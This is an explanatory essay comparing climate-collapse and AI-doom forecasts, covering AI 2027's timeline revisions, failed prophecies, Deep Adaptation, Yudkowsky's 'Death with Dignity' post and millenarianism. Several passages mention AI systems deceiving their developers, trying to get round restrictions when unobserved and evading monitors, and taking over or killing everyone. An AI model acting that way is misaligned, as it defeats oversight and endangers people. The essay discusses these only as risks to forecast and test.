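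Kokotajlo and Lifland presented *AI 2027* as "highly uncertain" and hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality". Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to about 2028, and some co-authors expected things to take longer. Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought the scenario's pace quite likely, though the scenario was not a forecast of extinction. Putting 2027 in the title also made it easy to mistake the story for a prediction.

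*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It estimates that progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the best system scored 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI had sped up the companies' own software research less than expected, and the race between companies was closer than in the scenario.

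One grade depends on which version of the forecast a reader uses. METR measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. This "time horizon" grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on a graph they had also shared, which contained an error. They reported both results. They also chose a way of averaging that made them look worse than a simple average of the individual predictions, which would have given 75%. However, they graded themselves, and some of the qualitative predictions they marked correct were easy. They admitted that one was already true when they published it.

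At 65% of the predicted pace, an event due 21 months after publication would take about 32 months, so the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two men then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates assume that the rest of the scenario will be late by the same proportion as its first months.

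By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved to late 2029. He defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Newspapers treated the revision as a reprieve. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) said the end of the world would have to be postponed. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* said the end was coming later and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after automated coding, so 2034 fits Lifland's slower forecast better than his.

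Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, treated the change as more significant. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he describes a story in which human-level AI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all", though even the scenario's fatal ending leaves people alive into the 2030s. His better argument, in his original review, was that any scenario so detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly. He also complained that politicians had based policy on the scenario without hearing from sceptics.

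In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction and moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved earlier by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again. The forecasters had stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and had added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. By late 2026 the group thought a system able to fully automate AI research was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

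On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported Kokotajlo's January revision as if it were current, six months after he had reversed much of it. A forecaster should revise in both directions when the evidence is mixed, but such revisions make the forecasts less useful for planning. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in the first few months of 2026, so a government should not treat any one of his dates as settled.

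### Forecasts that proved too slow

In 2021, Kokotajlo tried to describe the next five years of AI in a post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got most of it right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda, which had not appeared.

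Forecasters can overestimate AI progress on one measure and underestimate it on another in the same year, so calling them "too fast" or "too slow" requires naming the measure. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best system reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of the overshoot.

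A forecast can also fail narrowly. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. But *AI #196*, Zvi's Thanksgiving newsletter, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude have since proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of the seven. The missed deadline therefore did not prove that AI was nowhere near such work. The same collection also lists a programmer's prediction that his own company would build human-level AI by the end of 2025, and marks it false.

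Sceptics sometimes make dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in reply to Kokotajlo's scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may already have falsified the first prediction, but its author could reasonably disagree, since there is no agreed standard for what counts as "scary".

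### What people do after a prediction fails

People whose predictions fail may publicly assess the error and adjust their method, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. They may also give a later date, as Wadhams did in 2014, reinterpret the prediction as having come true in some other sense, or stop mentioning it. In *Science Is Self-Perpetuating*, the sceptical blogger Briggs notes that Wadhams gave no new date in a 2021 interview. Wadhams may have become more cautious, but without an explanation, readers can't tell what he changed his mind about.

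Many people base their view of how believers react to a failed prediction on one famous study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen. No saucers came. Early that morning Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and her followers, who had mostly avoided reporters, began telephoning newspapers.

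*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) attributes believers' persistence after a failed prophecy to cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it very painful to admit that the prophecy was false. The theory predicts that such a person, if supported by other believers, will keep the belief and try to recruit more people, because each convert makes it seem more plausible.

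*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues that Festinger's papers, which became available to researchers in 2025, contradict the book. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. It had sent out press releases and planned a book of Martin's teachings, and a magazine had printed one of its letters, though the psychologists said nobody had published it. The study's notes from before the failure describe members "pounding" at a group of teenagers to accept that they would be saved. The group broke up soon after the failure. Martin told a magazine editor in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prophecy.

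The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, which left her in despair. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. The study therefore can't show how the group would have behaved on its own.

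Kelly's case is stronger on the researchers' conduct than on the members' private beliefs. Martin and her two closest followers went on believing in messages from space, and Kelly found no record that the two followers ever formally recanted. They seem to have given up the prediction but kept the worldview behind it. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older account. Many later experiments that don't depend on Martin's group also support cognitive dissonance.

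Other studies count against a general rule that failure strengthens belief. Kelly cites research on a Baha'i group that became smaller and less committed after a failed prophecy, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully. Scholars can also overlook groups that collapsed, because there is nobody left to interview. A critic therefore can't assume that people who fear AI or climate collapse will become more fervent when a predicted date passes. Yudkowsky, himself a doomer, relied on Festinger's book in an essay about how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave, according to a forum discussion of Kelly's paper that shares its title, *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*.

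### Why nobody can confirm an extinction forecast

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Anyone who checks such forecasts will therefore find that all of them have failed so far, however good or bad the forecasters were. This would be true even if humanity had narrowly escaped extinction several times.

Survival is more likely if the danger was small, so it counts as evidence that the danger was small, even though we could never have observed the alternative. Suppose a prisoner faces fifty marksmen and every shot misses. He has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

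Humanity's survival is weak evidence against a forecast that put the chance of extinction at 10%, but strong evidence against a confident one. If one person gave extinction by 2026 a 99% chance and another gave it 1%, survival was 99 times more likely under the second forecast, so McPherson's unqualified prediction did very badly. Past failures also count against doom forecasters as a class. If a hundred independent forecasts had each described a real 10% risk, humanity would have had about a 0.003% chance of surviving them all.

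A failed date is weak evidence about a danger the forecaster wasn't describing. A doctor who wrongly tells a heavy smoker that he has a year to live has not shown that smoking is safe. McPherson's failed prediction is strong evidence against runaway warming within a decade, but it barely affects the case for expecting famine in a world 3°C warmer. If 2027 ends without a superintelligence, that will count more against Kokotajlo's latest timing than against the claim that a superintelligence would be hard to control.

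Outsiders have few ways to decide whom to believe about the future, and a record of failed predictions is one of them. Zvi says past predictive failures are "not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next, and he is right about where to direct effort. Some predictions are also easy to misreport before their dates arrive. Zvi describes Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, as warning in late 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If none happens, it will matter whether Christiano called a takeover likely or only possible.

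### Fairer tests

Because nobody can score the final outcome, a fair test has to use events on the way to it. Each prediction needs a date, a measure that both sides accept and a probability from each side. It is most useful where the two sides expect different things. These are some candidates:

| Prediction | If it comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The average temperature in 2026–2035 is at least 0.5°C higher than in 2016–2025 | Feedbacks may be much stronger than mainstream models assume | Evidence against runaway warming |
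| By 2035 famine has spread to several countries that are now middle-income | Supports forecasts that climate and other shocks can break food systems | Evidence against a near-term collapse of society |
| By the end of 2028 a leading AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | Supports Kokotajlo's short timelines | Supports those who expect slower automation |
| By the end of 2027 AI systems reliably finish month-long research projects inside companies | Test scores have been a good guide to real work | Test scores have exaggerated progress |

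Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's tests favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had implied. By contrast, NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for fully self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027, partly because a model outperformed human experts in a test of running experiments and interpreting the results. The test didn't include choosing which problem to work on, so Clark and Naam might both accept its result and still disagree.

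Tests of how fast AI progresses can't alone settle whether it will be dangerous, because fast progress could produce systems that stay under control. A more direct test would be for both sides to predict, before each new generation of models, how often the models will try to get round their restrictions when they appear to be unobserved, and how often monitors will catch them. If safety methods that worked on one generation keep working on the next, that would support critics such as Kraus, who expect developers to learn as they go. If the methods suddenly fail, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

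Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a long run of successes proves little about the first critical try. They would then have to say which results, short of everyone surviving a superintelligence, would lower their estimate of the danger.

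## Accepting the worst and acting anyway

People who expect a catastrophe still have to decide what to do until it comes. Jem Bendell and Eliezer Yudkowsky both tell their readers to stop assuming things will turn out well. Bendell wants people to prepare to live through the collapse of their society. Nobody can live through extinction, so Yudkowsky wants people to keep trying to prevent it even if they expect to fail.

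### The four questions of Deep Adaptation

Governments already pay for irrigation, drains and flood defences to cope with a changing climate. The Deep Adaptation Forum's *The Four "R's"* explains that Bendell called his programme "deep" to distinguish it from such projects, which assume that present society will continue. He offered questions rather than instructions because he thought collapse was too complex for anyone to manage by plan. In *The 5Rs of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2025) recalls that people used to cut off conversations about collapse with remarks like "we can't conclude that or we will have nothing to work towards", and he wanted to help them keep talking. His 2018 paper had three questions. He soon added a fourth, about reconciliation, partly because he saw some people who had accepted collapse rushing into things out of fear.

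| Theme | Question | Example of a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | What do we value most, and how can we keep it? | In Auroville, an experimental town in India, a group preparing for collapse helped migrant workers stranded by the pandemic |
| Relinquishment | What must we let go of to avoid making things worse? | People move away from a coast before the sea floods it |
| Restoration | What could we bring back to help us? | People go back to eating what is in season |
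| Reconciliation | With whom and what should we make peace, since we will all die? | People meet to talk about their fear and grief, so that they don't act out of panic |

Bendell prefers the psychologists' sense of "resilience", in which people may recover from a loss by changing their priorities and their idea of who they are. Planners often use the word for a city's ability to absorb a shock and go on developing. A town that permanently lost its power supply could be resilient in Bendell's sense if neighbours still looked after one another.

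The questions can conflict. The people of a fishing village may value their life by the sea above everything else, yet relinquishment might require them to give it up. The practices also differ in how much people lose if collapse never comes. Seasonal food and helpful neighbours are worth having anyway, but someone who has abandoned a house or a career has lost a great deal. Deep Adaptation doesn't specify how sure of collapse people should be before they make a sacrifice like that.

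### What *Breaking Together* adds

In *Breaking Together*, Bendell (2023) argues that collapse has already begun, with economies, energy supplies, food systems and the living world all failing at once. He mostly blames a debt-based monetary system, which he thinks drives economies to keep expanding and pushes people into destructive ways of life. He therefore added a fifth theme, reclamation, which concerns what people can take back from the systems that dominate them.

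One of Bendell's examples comes from an informal settlement in Mombasa, Kenya. Residents spent most of their earnings on goods from the city, which left them little cash for trading with each other. Grassroots Economics, an organisation started by the American physics graduate Will Ruddick, helped local businesses issue vouchers that they promised to accept as payment. The authorities jailed Ruddick and a colleague for several days while the central bank considered whether the vouchers were legal, but neither was charged. By 2023 there were more than fifty such systems in Kenya and elsewhere. The vouchers relieve an existing shortage of cash, so they are useful whether or not modern societies are collapsing, and their success is not evidence for Bendell's forecast.

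Bendell also answers the questions from his own life. He cut his paid work to a day and a half a week and moved to a much cheaper country, accepting that he would see his family only every year or two. He started a farm and learned a musical instrument. To make peace, he accepted that many people would reject his book and that some would welcome it and then act in ways that horrified him.

Bendell uses the stories of two women he met in 2018 to show that accepting collapse can make people more open rather than more withdrawn. Zori Tomova, a technology entrepreneur, was thinking of starting a plastics recycling business in Bulgaria. Bendell told her he was living as if the systems people depend on would have collapsed in most places by 2028. She dropped the recycling idea, ran workshops on human connection and became a life coach and shaman. Skeena Rathor, a therapist and Labour councillor,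 left a conference after his talk to be with her children, and later helped build Extinction Rebellion.

Rathor became a campaigner, as Bendell says people often do, but Tomova gave up an environmental project, which is closer to what Jeremy Lent feared when he called Deep Adaptation self-fulfilling. Both women later worked with Bendell or his allies, and he doesn't say how many listeners lost heart.

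In the book, Bendell calls people who come through grief and get busy "doomsters". "We dig garden beds, not bunkers," he writes. But he criticises those who retreat to their gardens and give up on politics, because an authoritarian government might seize their vegetables or a flood might wash them away. He thinks there is still time to reduce the harm, and that justice and freedom are worth defending even in a losing cause. World Literature Today's *Finding Freedom amidst Climate Collapse* notes that his critics had accused him of defeatism. That charge fits his view of whether society can be saved better than it fits his programme in this book, where he asks readers to organise, campaign and resist.

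### Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022

Yudkowsky's post began from the premise that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. He imagined a researcher at an AI company who finds signs that a new system may be planning to deceive people. The managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. Since the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, the company goes ahead. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

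Yudkowsky worried that people who believed this would stop trying. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short commentary on the post, lists three ways to prevent this. People could change their psychology so that long odds don't discourage them, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but a false belief tends to distort other beliefs. Or, as Yudkowsky suggested, they could change their goal from ensuring humanity's survival to improving its chances, however slightly. He called the amount of improvement "dignity". If a company's managers had at least received a clear warning before going ahead, humanity would die with more dignity than if nobody had looked for the danger.

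Much of the post warns against desperate schemes. One imaginary questioner has a clever plan and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead otherwise. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.1%, so the planner is preparing for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. The plan also uses people and money that could have gone into work suited to the actual situation.

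Another questioner suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm or to raise money. Yudkowsky answers that if a real chance of survival appeared, people would have to trust each other to take it, and the lies would have destroyed that trust. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. His position is a weaker safeguard against extreme and unethical acts than it sounds, because it depends partly on his forecast that no such act would save the world. A reader convinced that one would work might not feel bound by his ethics. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says he is "relatively" safe to be near as the world ends but failed to teach some of his admirers what he knows.

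### One bit of dignity

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so if the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). A project's dignity is then

log₂(odds with the project ÷ odds without it)

Each doubling of the odds earns one bit. Three projects that start from very different positions can earn the same amount:

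| Survival rises from | To | Odds of survival | Dignity earned | Lives saved on average, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.001 to 0.002 | 1 bit | 8 million |
| 50% | 67% | 1 to 2 | 1 bit | About 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99 to 199 | 1 bit | 40 million |

The measure counts small improvements in a bad position that a person thinking in whole percentages would round away. Yudkowsky joked about doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", where both zeros are small chances rounded down. Bits also add up, so ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. Yudkowsky agreed that enough dignity could in principle save everyone, but he expected only a handful of projects to gain a few bits before bad news cancelled them out.

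The measure doesn't show how many lives each bit saves on average. The project in the second row earns the same dignity as the one in the first but saves about 170 times as many lives on average. This doesn't affect a choice between two sure improvements from the same starting point, because the plan that gives the higher probability also gives the higher odds. But it matters to somebody deciding whether to work on AI or on a danger with better prospects. Yudkowsky seems to have used ordinary probability for that kind of decision. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked like roughly an even chance, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

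Log odds can also favour a different plan than average probability does when one of the plans is a gamble. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A cautious plan would certainly raise it to 2%, while a risky one would either raise it to 10% or cut it to 0.1%, with equal chances. The risky plan gives humanity a 5% chance on average, more than twice as much as the cautious one. But it adds only 0.06 bits of dignity on average, against 1 bit for the cautious plan, because the possible loss nearly cancels the possible gain. Somebody who maximised average dignity would therefore choose the cautious plan, despite its lower average chance of survival. That caution may be useful in a field where people overrate their own clever schemes, but calling the measure "dignity" makes it hard to see that it involves a choice about risk.

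Nobody can measure these bits. A commenter on a reply to the post offers the defence that people can sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. This is plausible when the choice is between passing on a warning and suppressing it, but less plausible when it is between two research projects, because the one that looks nobler may be useless.

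### How much of it was a joke?

At the end of the post, a questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things got desperate. When the questioner asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky advises working out what is true. He had decided to speak plainly about doom, but he also wanted to give readers who might panic an easy way out.

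Many readers were confused, so Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed. As far as he knew, the only jokes were the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer about April Fool's Day. The rest sincerely described Yudkowsky's views and an attitude he found motivating. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share his estimate or attitude. In a survey Bensinger had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the danger at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%, so at least three of them were far more hopeful than Yudkowsky was in the post.

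Bensinger's account settles what Yudkowsky meant, but because of the joke, readers had to work out which sentences were serious before they could tell how close to zero Yudkowsky's estimate was. The headline about MIRI's strategy also made one man's attitude look like the institute's policy.

### Playing to your outs

Some readers found the post demoralising. One commenter said that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Another doubted that it would make anyone happier or more productive. But a third said it had convinced him to work on alignment, because he realised that the experts had no plan. Commenters are not a fair sample of a post's readers, so these reactions show only that the post could discourage some people and motivate others.

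In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage, works out which cards would win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish pointed out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He pictured such a patient as peaceful and resigned, and the card player as careful and engaged. He also said a leading alignment researcher had told him their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure, though he didn't know how common this was.

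The strongest objection in the comments was that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. A person may therefore ruin an out he never noticed while chasing one he has imagined. Someone who thinks delaying AI is the only hope, for instance, may talk himself into a reckless way of delaying it. Another commenter expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs would undermine one another's efforts.

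Ladish replied that his advice did not justify carrying out bad plans, and that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at executing them. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which is not reassuring because the attack killed more than a dozen people. His stronger argument was that too few people were trying to make good plans, and that criticism alone would not produce any. Looking for outs encourages people to search for plans, but Yudkowsky's version is better at stopping them from believing in whatever plan they find.

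### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). In early 2024 it announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. According to its newsletter that April, MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop advanced AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) stated the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

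The new strategy fits the reasoning of the 2022 post better than it may seem. Yudkowsky had argued that two careful companies would achieve nothing by stopping if a third carried on. A ban enforced by governments everywhere is meant to stop the third company too. In Ladish's terms, MIRI had given up on one out and begun playing to another. But "relatively more hopeful" is a modest claim, because an agreement can look more promising than alignment and still be unlikely.

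A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do such different work. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) could cite a bestselling book, a draft international agreement, regular talks with policymakers in Washington and testimony to Canada's House of Commons. It was also trying to raise $6 million. Its work has drawn attention, but no government has yet agreed to the halt it wants. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a halt is the only one of the approaches its researchers compared that avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

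### Is this fatalism?

Bendell and Yudkowsky give similar advice about hope. Bendell tells people to do what seems useful "without attachment to outcome", and Yudkowsky tells them not to invest all their emotion in a reward they probably won't get. But they disagree about making peace. Bendell, under his theme of reconciliation, asks people to make peace as they face their own mortality. Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous" when an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting certain death and no longer regretting it.

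The difference follows from what each expects. Bendell's followers can prepare for a collapse, and might see some of their preparations work, because there would be survivors to feed. Extinction would leave nobody to keep, restore or relinquish anything. Deep Adaptation's questions could still help people prepare for a lesser AI disaster, such as a long failure of power and communications, but the 2022 post is about a catastrophe with no survivors, so it focuses entirely on prevention.

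A fatalist thinks that nothing people do will change the outcome, so someone can be a fatalist about one outcome and not another. Bendell is a fatalist about collapse, but not about how many people go hungry or how people treat each other.

Yudkowsky was not a fatalist even in 2022, despite calling survival "unattainable". He advised people to earn dignity by improving the odds, which would make no sense if no action could change them. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* is clearer, calling the default outcome "lethal" but the situation "not hopeless". In IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% but adds, "I don't think it's inevitable." In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving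 away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

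## Are these millenarian movements?

Some early Christians, relying on the Book of Revelation, expected Christ to return and rule on Earth for a thousand years before the Last Judgement. Millenarianism takes its name from that reign, but scholars now use the word for any belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world. Critics apply it to people who fear climate collapse or AI doom, often to suggest that they have mistaken an old religious story for science. Whether the criticism is fair depends on how closely these fears resemble millenarian beliefs, and on whether a resemblance would be a reason to think them false.

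### Cohn's five marks

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, Cohn (1957) studied sects among the rootless poor of medieval Europe. Some of these sects expected to found a kingdom without suffering or sin after a final massacre of the wicked. Cohn listed five features that millenarian movements always attribute to salvation.

| Salvation is | Climate collapse movements | AI pessimism |
|---|---|---|
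| Collective: the faithful enjoy it together | Weak fit, because lower emissions would help everyone | Weak fit, because a halt would protect everyone |
| Earthly: it happens in this world | Fits | Fits |
| Imminent: it comes soon and suddenly | Collapse may come soon, but recovery would be slow | Fits hopes for a friendly superintelligence, but not the demand for a long halt |
| Total: the new life is perfect | Fits some visions of a new society | Fits the same hopes, but not the demand for a halt |
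| Miraculous: supernatural powers help | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit, though a superintelligence would have a similar role |

Almost any political campaign would pass the "earthly" test, and most would pass a loose version of the "collective" one. People who want free hospitals, for example, also want a shared benefit in this world. Cohn's version of "collective" is stricter because the benefit goes to the faithful. Cutting emissions would benefit people who had denied global warming as well as the protesters, and a treaty that prevented a hostile superintelligence would also save everyone who had dismissed the idea.

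Both movements often describe catastrophe as close, but Cohn was writing about how soon salvation would come. Jem Bendell expected a near-term collapse and gave no date for anything better. Even with the fastest possible emissions cuts, the seas would keep rising for centuries. Some people who fear AI think a friendly superintelligence would remake the world within a few years. But Cohn's medieval rebels tried to bring about their paradise, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares campaign for a halt that would postpone any such paradise.

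Climate groups come closest to the "total" mark when they demand a new kind of society. In a 1995 study, Martha Lee found that Earth First!, an American group that advocated sabotage against logging and dams, met every mark except "miraculous". Skrimshire (2019), in *Activism for End Times*, reports her finding but thinks she was too ready to see any challenge to the state as a threat. He also quotes a critic who called Extinction Rebellion a "new millenarian cult", and a climate campaigner who compared it with the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Münster. But Extinction Rebellion's main demands were that governments tell the truth about the climate, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and let a citizens' assembly decide how. The date was extremely ambitious, but meeting it would not have changed society totally, since illness, crime and disputes over taxes would remain.

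Hopes for a friendly superintelligence fit this criterion far better. People who hold them expect it to end disease, scarcity and perhaps death, which is close to what Cohn called "perfection itself". Yudkowsky had such hopes around 2001. He and Soares now argue that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. Their argument doesn't depend on a future paradise, and if companies did stop, the world would stay much as it is.

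Neither climate doomism nor AI doom involves a supernatural being. A superintelligence might have powers that people once attributed to gods, but that wouldn't make it imaginary, since nuclear weapons have such powers too.

### Salvation for whom?

The best-known comparison of AI with religion is about people who are optimistic about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to copy their minds into machines and live on as software.

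In an excerpt from his later book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, published in ThePrint, Robert Geraci argues that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are really "eschatological", because they depict the end of times without the better world that apocalyptic believers expect to follow. By this standard, the bleakest climate and AI forecasts are eschatological too. Guy McPherson predicted human extinction. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a superintelligence kills everyone, including the people who warned about it. Bendell expects survivors, but he doesn't promise that people who accept collapse will be among them.

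In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot argues that plans to upload minds or leave the planet would serve a rich elite, and that today's AI already treats people unequally, for example when facial recognition misidentifies Black faces. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's hopeful future, but it has little bearing on a warning that everyone, including the rich, will die.

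Timnit Gebru, who researches the harms of existing AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the optimists with the pessimists. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) is named after their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a hope of using technology to move humanity beyond its present limits. They trace that hope to twentieth-century eugenics and think it drives the race to build human-level AI. They would prefer engineers to build limited systems that people can test for a specific purpose.

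The modern fear of AI doom partly grew out of a hope for the Singularity that met nearly all of Cohn's marks. Torres points out in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that Yudkowsky co-founded a conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil, one of Geraci's main examples, and the investor Peter Thiel. An email list that Yudkowsky started in 2001 advertised discussion of how to speed up the Singularity. He continued to expect an immensely powerful machine but lost his confidence that it would save anyone. This history doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are worried, since they had spent decades in mainstream AI research.

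### Prophecy and politics in the climate movement

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw accepts that climate change is dangerous but objects to how people talk about it. In *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), he argued that stories of a catastrophe threatening all humanity turn carbon dioxide into a common enemy and leave the response to experts and managers, so people stop arguing about who profits from the present economy and who should give up what. Skrimshire notes that Swyngedouw borrowed a line from the French philosopher Alain Badiou, who adapted Marx's phrase about religion to call concern for the rights of nature "a contemporary form of the opium of the people". According to ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025), Swyngedouw held in 2025 that the apocalypse has already reached some people and not others, and so is not a future event.

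His criticism works well against slogans that treat humanity as one endangered family, but less well against Bendell, who blames a debt-based monetary system, or Extinction Rebellion, which named governments as its opponents and blocked roads to pressure them.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, Taylor Dotson, who studies science and technology at New Mexico Tech, recalls spending the 2010s expecting climatic horrors and a shortage of fossil fuel. He compares himself to a recovered follower of William Miller, an American preacher who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in about 1843. When that time passed, one of Miller's followers worked out a new date, 22 October 1844, which Miller accepted shortly beforehand. Tens of thousands of people waited for it, having forgiven debts and left their fields unsown.

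Dotson distinguishes predictions from prophecies. When a prediction fails, the person who made it should reconsider the theory behind it, but believers reinterpret a failed prophecy and keep using it as a moral warning. One of his examples is Genevieve Guenther's defence of *The Uninhabitable Earth*, David Wallace-Wells's book about the worst effects of warming. Guenther said that scientists who thought the book too gloomy were timid and lacked imagination. If disagreement only proves that critics are timid, no scientist's criticism can count as evidence against the book.

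*AI 2027* is a prediction by Dotson's standard, because its forecasters published their errors and moved their dates both earlier and later. Bendell is a mixed case, because he softened several claims after criticism but kept "inevitable collapse".

Dotson also checks some of the book's facts. Wallace-Wells blamed heat for an epidemic of kidney disease among sugarcane workers in El Salvador, but Dotson points to silica in the ash of burnt cane. Many kidney researchers still suspect heat and dehydration, so Dotson may be wrong. New measurements could settle that dispute, but not whether the book resembles Revelation closely enough to be suspect.

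Dotson warns fellow critics that blaming the world's troubles on deluded doomists repeats the story of the righteous few and the corrupt majority. His warning also applies to his publisher's camp, the ecomodernists, who favour nuclear power and intensive farming and sometimes treat opponents of economic growth as enemies of progress. He suggests inviting alarmed citizens to hearings on where to put wind and solar farms, so they can meet reasonable people with conflicting interests.

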